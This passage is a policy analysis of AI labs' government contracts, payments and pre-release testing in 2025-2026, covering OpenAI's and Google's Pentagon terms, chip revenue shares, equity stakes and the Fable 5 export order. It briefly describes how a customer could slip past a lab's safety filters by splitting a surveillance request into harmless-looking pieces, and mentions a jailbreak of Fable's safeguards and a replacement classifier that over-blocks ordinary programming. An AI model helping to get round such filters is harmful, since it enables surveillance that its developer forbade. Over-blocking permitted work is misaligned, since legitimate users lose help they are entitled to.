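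The original wording restricted less than the red lines suggest. The weapons clause barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this to existing surveillance laws. It didn't mention information bought from data brokers, which was an obvious gap because agencies can often buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

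After widespread criticism, OpenAI negotiated an amendment and published it on 2 March. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the service. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled statements that week raised further doubts about how far it would go to please the government. Still, the amendment improved the agreement and took only a few days.

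The ban still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose information officials collect while looking for someone else. The ban also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that it forbids nothing the law permits.

OpenAI can notice a breach much more easily than Anthropic could. It provides the model only through the cloud and runs its own safety filters, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers by type. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI says it can therefore check for itself whether anyone crosses a red line, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also says that cloud access alone can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon or close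 to it. That may be true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then have to rely on the contract and the filters to prevent this use.

OpenAI claims that all this gives its agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract. That is true for detection, but Anthropic's wording was stronger because it prohibited the two uses even if the government considered them lawful.

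The Pentagon's fear of disruption should apply more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, since OpenAI has "full discretion" over filters that can block a request and Anthropic had no such control. The department accepted OpenAI's terms anyway. Perhaps officials trusted OpenAI more. They may also have cared less about technical control than about getting a supplier to concede that the law, as officials read it, sets the limits on use.

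OpenAI says its limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They give a version date for only one of the rules they cite, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence that cites it concerns testing. A court could easily read "Department policy" in the weapons clause as whatever the policy is at the time. A lab that wants the current standard to keep applying should say so in the clause itself and give a date for every law and policy the clause mentions.

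Many people doubted the agreement from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts their reasoning that if Hegseth wouldn't give Anthropic these protections, the ones he gave OpenAI must be weaker or even "completely toothless". Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI replied that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and had told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation.

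Outsiders can't settle the argument because most of the contract is secret. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of an earlier contract update that was released through a freedom of information lawsuit. It required models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says this was a draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after the company rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. In the classified agreement of 27 February, the section with the same heading is completely blacked out.

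The released document shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less often, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to weaken its safeguards. The Pentagon made this request in a part of the contract that has nothing to do with permitted uses, so a lab should read the technical specifications as carefully as the usage terms. A limit on use has little effect if another section requires the lab to train a model that rarely refuses.

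### What other labs accepted

Google signed its own agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, while some of its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". It also says the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to a passage first reported by The Information and quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

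Google's reported agreement uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", the phrase lawyers use for a binding duty. It is also unclear whether human oversight would make both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons acceptable, or only the weapons. Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. On the reported terms, Google has less protection than OpenAI in both the contract wording and the safety settings.

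By early May the Pentagon had little reason to make an exception for anyone. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that it announced further deals on 1 May and listed eight companies that had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could defend its deal by pointing to all the others and to the legal and business risks of refusing. Anthropic's punishment had made those risks clear.

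### Federal contract rules on AI

Hegseth's memo covers only the military. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has proposed a standard clause. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have gone into all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the clause would override suppliers' safety policies.

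The draft would have affected labs that never signed a government contract. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have to certify that the lab behind its software complied with the whole clause, even though the company could not negotiate the lab's standard terms.

GSA published a revised clause on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the clause now concerns contractors that process government data with large language models. The new version scales back the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also requires the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for breach. The clause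 was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

A lab that sells to civilian agencies may therefore have more room for limits on use than one that sells to the Pentagon. GSA also published its drafts, so every supplier could read the terms and object before signing. A lab that dislikes such a clause should comment on it while it is a draft, when many other companies share its interest in changing it.

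### Four ways to write a limit

The contracts of 2025 and 2026 contain, or nearly contained, four kinds of limit. An outright ban forbids a named use. A reference to existing law forbids only what the law forbids. With a technical safeguard, the lab runs filters that can block a request. An exception on request lets the customer ask permission for a use the contract otherwise prohibits.

| Kind of limit | Who decides what it covers | How the lab would notice a breach | If the law later allows more |
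|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | The customer at first, then a court if the lab objects | Only from logs, an audit, an informant or the press | The ban stays |
| Reference to existing law | The government's lawyers, unless a court disagrees | Usually only after an official inquiry or a court case | The limit loosens, unless the contract fixes the old law by date |
| Technical safeguard the lab keeps | The lab, through its filters | From blocked requests and unusual patterns in the logs | The filter stays until the lab changes it |
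| Exception on request | The lab, case by case | It learns of requests in advance, but not of uses that nobody asks about | The lab may take the new law into account but needn't agree |

Suppose an office that guards military bases buys the location records of two million phones from a data broker. It wants a model from Alder, the imaginary lab, to find every phone that was near any of three bases during last month's protests, identify its owner and write a profile of that person from social media. The office expects about 600 profiles. Its lawyers conclude that no law forbids this, because the office bought the data on the open market.

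If the contract bans "mass surveillance of Americans", Alder would say the request is plainly forbidden. The office could reply that 600 profiles aren't "mass" surveillance. Alder should have settled this when it drafted the clause, for example by banning any search through personal data about Americans whom the office has no individual reason to suspect. That wording covers the request, because the model would search two million people's records to find the 600. But if the model runs on a classified network that Alder can't see, as Claude did, the office could go ahead anyway and Alder might never find out.

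If the contract refers only to existing law, the office can proceed. Alder could object only if a court or another authority later ruled the purchase illegal. OpenAI's amended wording would probably stop the request because it specifically mentions deliberate tracking with purchased data, even though the rest of OpenAI's contract relies heavily on existing law.

If Alder runs its own filters, they might flag the request because it combines two million phone records with a question about protesters. One of Alder's cleared engineers could then review it. The office could get around the filters by matching phones to names with other software and asking Alder's model for one profile at a time, so that each request resembled an ordinary background check. To detect this, Alder would have to look for patterns across hundreds of requests, and it would need the right to keep and read the logs. The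 contract must also specify who may change the filters. If Alder had promised to adjust them whenever officials asked, as Google reportedly has, the office could ask Alder to let the request through.

If the contract allows exceptions on request, the office has to explain its plan before it starts. Alder could refuse the search for protesters but approve a narrower one, such as for phones that were inside a base on the night somebody cut through its fence. This is the most flexible arrangement, but it makes Alder a judge of security operations, the role Thayer objects to. It also takes time, and an office that expects a refusal may not ask.

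Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the military buy location data to protect its bases. Alder's outright ban would still forbid the search, but the government would have a stronger objection because elected legislators had considered and approved the practice. A contract that refers to existing law would allow the search more clearly than before, unless it specified the law as of an earlier date. The filters would keep blocking the search until Alder changed them, and Alder could still refuse an exception. If Congress instead prohibited the purchases, a contract that refers to existing law would forbid the search at once, and Alder could no longer lawfully approve an exception.

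### Combining the four

Alder would get the best protection by combining outright bans with filters and logs. It should reserve the bans for the few uses that endanger people outside the contract, and define each one with examples of what is allowed and what isn't. The filters and logs would help it notice breaches. If the government won't let Alder's staff see classified logs, an independent auditor with the right clearances could read them and tell Alder only whether the department had kept to the limits.

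Exceptions need rules that work in an emergency. The two sides could approve some categories of use in advance, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles without waiting for a human to approve each shot. For everything else, Alder could keep a cleared employee on call and promise an answer within an hour. A contract could also let a commander act without approval in a narrow set of emergencies and report it the next day. Alder should agree to that only where a wrong decision wouldn't do the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent.

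Alder can address the fear of disruption by promising not to withdraw the model suddenly. It could agree to help with the move to another supplier and to keep the current version running for six months after any dispute begins, the same period Trump gave the Pentagon to stop using Claude. The promise shouldn't cover any use that the contract forbids.

The Pentagon would probably reject the outright bans as long as Hegseth's policy stands. Alder would then have to decide whether it could accept an "any lawful use" clause with an addition like OpenAI's, in which the department agrees in writing that a particular practice is not a permitted use. Officials who say they don't intend to track Americans with purchased data give up very little by signing that. If they won't sign it, Alder should assume they want to keep the option, and it should turn the contract down.

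## Paying with money, shares or discounts

A lab that won't give up its limits on use may still be able to offer the government money. A payment doesn't change the model's safeguards, so it looks like an ordinary commercial term, but it can give the officials who judge the lab's products a reason to want them to sell well.

### The revenue share on chips for China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences, as Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*. The companies had designed these chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, to satisfy earlier export limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the fee was Trump's idea and the money would help pay down the national debt, according to Zafar in *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s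 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*.

The arrangement can't have raised much money. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in one quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune reported. The government's 15 percent share would have been $750 million. But NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, which would make the government's share $9 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, and the government's share of that would have been nearly $60 million. These shares are calculated from sales and don't show that either company paid.

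In December Trump offered new terms for a much better chip, the H200. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it delivers almost six times the performance of the H20. TechInformed reported that the government would take 25 percent as an import tax, collected when the chips entered the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed the tariff on the H200 and similar chips, including AMD's MI325X, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026).

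Nvidia then found that it also needed China's permission. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies. According to The Daily Upside, Beijing refused to approve the sales because it wanted to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and Nvidia confirmed that it had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that Nvidia's November forecast still assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

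Nvidia lost little by agreeing to pay a percentage of the sales, because it owed almost nothing when they didn't happen. If it had paid a lump sum in advance, it would have bought a permission it couldn't use. A lab that pays for an export licence should first check whether the importing country will let the product in.

### Was the revenue share legal?

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Fortune (2025) that the 15 percent share of sales revenue was effectively a tax, even if officials called it a fee. He did not expect the arrangement to last, and within four months the government was offering different terms for a different chip.

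The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) supports Scissors. The government had charged exporters a percentage of the value of their cargo to pay for maintaining harbours. The Court unanimously held that this was a tax, because a user fee has to match the service the exporter receives. The same reasoning applies to chip licences, because a licence to sell $1 billion of chips doesn't cost officials a thousand times as much to review as a licence to sell $1 million.

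The government could answer that the clause covers only goods exported from an American state, and that H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China never pass through one. But whatever route the chips take, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Officials could reply that the companies offered the money voluntarily, but that is hard to believe when the payment came with the licence.

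Collecting the later charge as a tariff avoids some of these problems, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports. But the White House exempted chips imported to build up the American technology industry, so the tariff falls largely on chips bound for re-export. A court could decide that it is really an export tax.

A court can rule only if somebody sues, and the companies with the clearest right to sue are the ones that wanted the licences. According to Fortune, Nvidia warned its investors that a revenue share could lead to litigation and help competitors that don't have to pay one. A lab should assume that a payment like this could end suddenly, and its contract should specify whether the licence remains valid if a court strikes the payment down.

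### The Intel stake

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of almost 10 percent. The government paid with about $8.9 billion in subsidies that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the government takes shares in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition. The libertarian Cato Institute estimates that the administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies (reported in Fortune, 2026).

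The government's Intel shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, though chip stocks in general had also done very well, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But the government sets tariffs and export rules for the whole chip industry, and it now gains when those rules favour Intel over its competitors.

### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

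In June 2026 Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies" that develop AI (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). That week Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Trump said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics.

Proposals for government stakes differ greatly on control. Under Sanders's plan, the government would use its voting shares to put people on company boards and block decisions it considered harmful, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a voluntary donation of shares to a public fund. He told Sanders that he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support a stake as high as 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposed government stakes altogether and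 warned of nationalization, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

Cabinet members also disagreed about where the shares should go. Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reports that most of the industry apart from OpenAI disliked the idea. Lutnick's department tests new models and can restrict their export, so he was helping to plan an investment in companies that his staff review.

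In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. Axios reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Anthropic has instead supported a general policy of giving people capital accounts, with priority for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

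The plan also faces a legal obstacle. The government used an existing subsidy law, the CHIPS Act, to acquire its Intel shares, but Axios expects that a deal with the AI labs would need a new act of Congress.

An AI sovereign wealth fund was still only a proposal in late August, when *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) argued that it might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Such a risk might tempt a lab to offer shares even if no official has asked for any, and its investors might gladly give up 5 percent to remove it.

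### Models for a dollar

In August and September 2025 the GSA arranged for four labs to supply their models almost free. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents through 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

Suppose Alder normally charges $240 a year for each user. An agency with 50,000 employees would get $12 million of service for its dollar. The deal would cost Alder less than that, because Alder would lose only what it spends on computing power and support for those employees, plus any sales it would otherwise have made. In return, Alder would gain users and perhaps some goodwill. The token price also makes the deal a sale rather than a gift, which is useful because federal law limits when agencies can accept free services.

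The government's goodwill toward Anthropic lasted about six months, until Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The order covered the civilian agencies that had bought Claude for a dollar, though they had no part in the dispute over military use.

A low price can make a customer dependent if the product is hard to remove. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period after a series of cyberattacks. Former salespeople said the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades and start paying, since replacing them would be expensive and disruptive. An AI assistant that employees open in a browser is much easier to replace. Even the Pentagon, by its own account, moved most of its AI work to other suppliers within four months.

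Google's and xAI's discounts hadn't ended by early December 2026, so agencies don't yet know what those models will cost them in the long run. An agency that accepts such an offer should get the later price in writing and keep its data in a form that another supplier can use. The lab should also publish the later price, because a sudden increase would give officials a grievance against the lab.

### How payment changes a regulator's decision

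Suppose Alder wants to sell its newest model abroad and has agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. If officials expect $10 billion in sales, refusing permission costs the government $1.5 billion.

Suppose also that the sales would earn Alder $2 billion in profit before the payment, but officials expect them to do $3 billion of damage to national security. Officials should refuse, since the country would lose $1 billion. The revenue share doesn't change this, because it only moves $1.5 billion from Alder's shareholders to the Treasury. But an official who treats the payment as an extra benefit will add it to the $2 billion, get $3.5 billion, and approve the sales. Adding the payment would be correct only if Alder raised its prices so that foreign customers bore the cost.

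A shareholding affects many more decisions. If Alder is worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake is worth $50 billion. A safety order that reduces Alder's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. The stake could also lose value if officials opened an investigation, published a bad test result or bought from Birch instead.

OpenAI's idea of having the government take equal stakes in all the leading labs would reduce favouritism. If the order drove customers to Birch and raised its value by $60 billion, a government that owned 5 percent of both companies would lose only $2 billion. But it would lose far more from a rule that applied to all the labs.

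| What officials do | What the government holds | What the government loses |
|---|---|---:|
| Refuse $10 billion of Alder's sales | 15% of the revenue | $1.5 billion |
| Issue an order that cuts Alder's value by $100 billion | 5% of Alder | $5 billion |
| Issue the same order, and Birch gains $60 billion | 5% of Alder and Birch | $2 billion |
| Make a rule that cuts the value of three $1 trillion labs by a tenth | 5% of all three | $15 billion |

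Equal stakes would therefore discourage general safety rules more than orders against one company. A lab that hopes to make its own precautions mandatory across the industry should be wary of equal stakes.

These sums are small for a government that spends $1.5 billion about every two hours, so a sensible one wouldn't let them influence its judgment. Individual officials may care about them more, because they can take credit for a profit. Axios reported that Trump said he "should be a stockbroker" when he talked about the Intel deal. An official whose safety order reduced the value of a holding like that by $5 billion could expect pressure from superiors.

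Owning shares in a lab would give a government little extra reason to guard against a disaster caused by the lab's model. The government would lose money in such a disaster, which might make it more careful, but it should already be careful because the disaster would harm its citizens.

The Minerals Management Service, a United States agency, both collected royalties on offshore oil and inspected the rigs for safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Within weeks the interior secretary decided to break up the agency because its missions conflicted. A national commission later found that collecting revenue had come to dominate the agency's work at the expense of safety. It also blamed a lack of funds and technical skill, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the agency's role in collecting royalties.

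### The case for paying

Payment could give the public a share of an industry that may take many people's jobs. Sanders argues that the public has earned this share, because companies trained their models on the work of writers and artists everywhere, as Zuckerman explains. Taxpayers also fund some of the research and infrastructure these companies rely on.

How much people would get depends on the size of the stake. Sanders's office values his 50 percent fund at $7 trillion and says it could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. On the same assumptions, a 5 percent stake would pay $100 a year. Even that might be delayed, since OpenAI's internal documents projected a total loss of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, as Fortune reported. Until the company makes a profit, the fund could pay dividends only by selling shares or using other money.

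Money is also safer for a lab to trade than a safeguard, because overpaying for a permit mainly hurts the lab's own shareholders. The lab should decide beforehand which budget the payment will come from, so that the money doesn't come out of safety work.

### Does payment buy leniency?

People were suspicious of OpenAI's proposal because the 5 percent figure came out days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, the company's newest model, as Tom's Hardware noted. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. But Altman had first raised the idea with Trump early in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), well before the government began reviewing releases. So he didn't come up with it to get GPT-5.6 released, though he may have found it more useful once the model was waiting for approval.

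No public evidence connects the offer of shares with the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July. But the review standards are unpublished, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the offer had influenced officials. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get tariff exemptions in Trump's first term, so such influence is plausible.

The H200 terms raise a similar concern, because the government charged a higher percentage for a more powerful chip, which is a greater security risk. A tax can't make a dangerous export safe, and Scissors warned that risking security for the sake of revenue "is effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". The government did also require an inspection and limit sales to approved customers, and some officials believe that selling American chips keeps China from developing its own.

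### Who can't afford to pay

A revenue share is a fairly light burden on small companies, because a company with few sales owes little. Near-free subscriptions are a much heavier one. A lab with billions from investors can serve the federal workforce at a loss for a year, but a start-up that has to cover its computing costs can't. If agencies choose suppliers during that year, the start-up may lose the market before it can compete at a normal price.

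Shares could have the same effect. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Customers might expect officials to protect a lab that the government partly owned. A small, little-known company can't gain that reputation by offering the government 5 percent of its shares.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

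**Non-voting shares** stop officials from using the stake to run the company. For example, they would have prevented the Pentagon from using a government vote to remove a lab's limits on use. But the government still profits when the share price rises, so non-voting shares don't make a regulator any more willing to issue a costly order. They also remove the one safety benefit in Sanders's plan, the power to block a dangerous decision from inside the company.

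**An independent fund** can solve more of the problem if it sells the shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests money from the country's oil industry in thousands of companies around the world. Zuckerman notes that it holds more than $2 trillion. An American fund could sell its AI shares on a fixed timetable and buy a broad mix of other investments. If it kept the shares, the government would still own part of the companies it regulates, even if the fund's managers were independent.

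Trump Accounts come close to this because the law lets them hold only index funds that follow the whole US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Bessent's plan would therefore require changing the law or selling the donated shares first. Once a lab is listed and joins the main indexes, these accounts will own a little of it without any deal between the lab and the government.

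**A tax on all companies** removes the bargaining. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, which gives it a larger financial interest in each profitable lab than a 5 percent stake would. That interest rarely corrupts a safety decision, because Congress sets the rate in public and a company can't offer to pay more in return for a permit. Proposals for AI include a percentage of pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Axios quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." Companies would lobby over the rate, and the government would still want the industry to grow, but neither pressure would depend on whether officials approved a particular model.

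**A fee that doesn't depend on the decision** is a good way to pay for the review itself. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration when they apply to sell a new medicine, and the agency keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. Congress could let reviewers of AI models charge the same way, with lower fees for small labs. An agency can still become too friendly with an industry that funds it, as critics of the drug fees have long complained, but at least it doesn't lose money by rejecting any one application.

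If officials ask Alder for money before any such law exists, Alder should offer the Treasury a fixed amount, owed whether or not it gets the permit, on published terms that are also open to Birch. Officials who only wanted to fund their work could accept that. If they insist on a percentage of the sales they allow, Alder should ask for the safety decision to go to people who neither collect the money nor report to those who do. It shouldn't offer anyone shares while it is waiting for approval of a model.

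## Agreeing to government testing before release

No American statute requires labs to get federal approval before releasing a model, but by the summer of 2026 leading labs were waiting for it anyway. The practice grew out of agreements that let officials examine a model early but gave them no say over what the lab did next.

### From early access to an official threshold

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the administration later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

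Labs were already giving CAISI extensive access by then. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators could see what the model itself could do. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and doesn't mention approving or blocking a release.

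A lab gave up little by agreeing to this testing. CAISI might find a flaw before an attacker did, and the lab could release its model even if CAISI objected. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended this kind of testing that same week as a way to avoid "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on testing on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give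 the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early. The order says that none of this authorises mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. A lab could therefore give officials a month, spend several more weeks with the partners, and only then launch publicly. The order doesn't say what happens if officials are still worried after the 30 days.

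### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. The government's framework wasn't due until August, so Anthropic had no procedure to follow. It still spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

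Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing for records about the government's AI reviews. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

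The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic said officials had given the company only verbal evidence. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China getting access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs an export licence. Officials fairly regularly send such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

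Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and that other companies' public models had the same abilities. It also warned that no lab knows how to make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled models over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

On 26 June the government sent another letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nearly nineteen days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners at that point.

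### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Between the two letters, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences Fable's legitimate users.

Anthropic announced four commitments along with the models' return, and described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

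- earlier government access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- staff and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research with the government
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

A lab can make most of these concessions with a clear conscience, and Anthropic had already been doing pre-release testing with the government for nearly two years. The research commitment is more open to abuse because it includes teams for "shared government priorities", a phrase that a later official could apply to almost anything. But nothing on the list weakened a safeguard. In June the Commerce Department was pressing Anthropic to tighten its limits, whereas the Pentagon had pressed it to loosen them in February.

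It is less clear whether the public needed the new classifier. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that good, the case for an emergency recall looks weak. But only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI, the one agency that could have settled the question, to pause its public reports while they carried out the June order.

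### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned. It showed the government the model and its plans beforehand. Officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The company said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

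OpenAI released the model widely thirteen days later, on 9 July. The day before, Axios had reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites that phrase as evidence that officials now approve releases. The White House denied having approved the model.

No order forced OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the controls influenced its decision, but they would have influenced most companies. Suppose a two-week delay before launch would cost Alder $50 million, and a sudden recall after launch would cost it $400 million, because customers would already depend on the model. Alder should accept the delay if it thinks the chance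 of a recall after refusing is more than one in eight. After 12 June, few labs would have put the chance much lower than that.

Each lab can reach this conclusion separately, without a threat from any official. Once they all do, a request to wait has the same effect as a permit requirement, except that no law specifies what a lab must show to get approval.

### The unpublished framework

The framework the June order called for was finished by 1 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it three days later with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. One official told Axios that the government wouldn't "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

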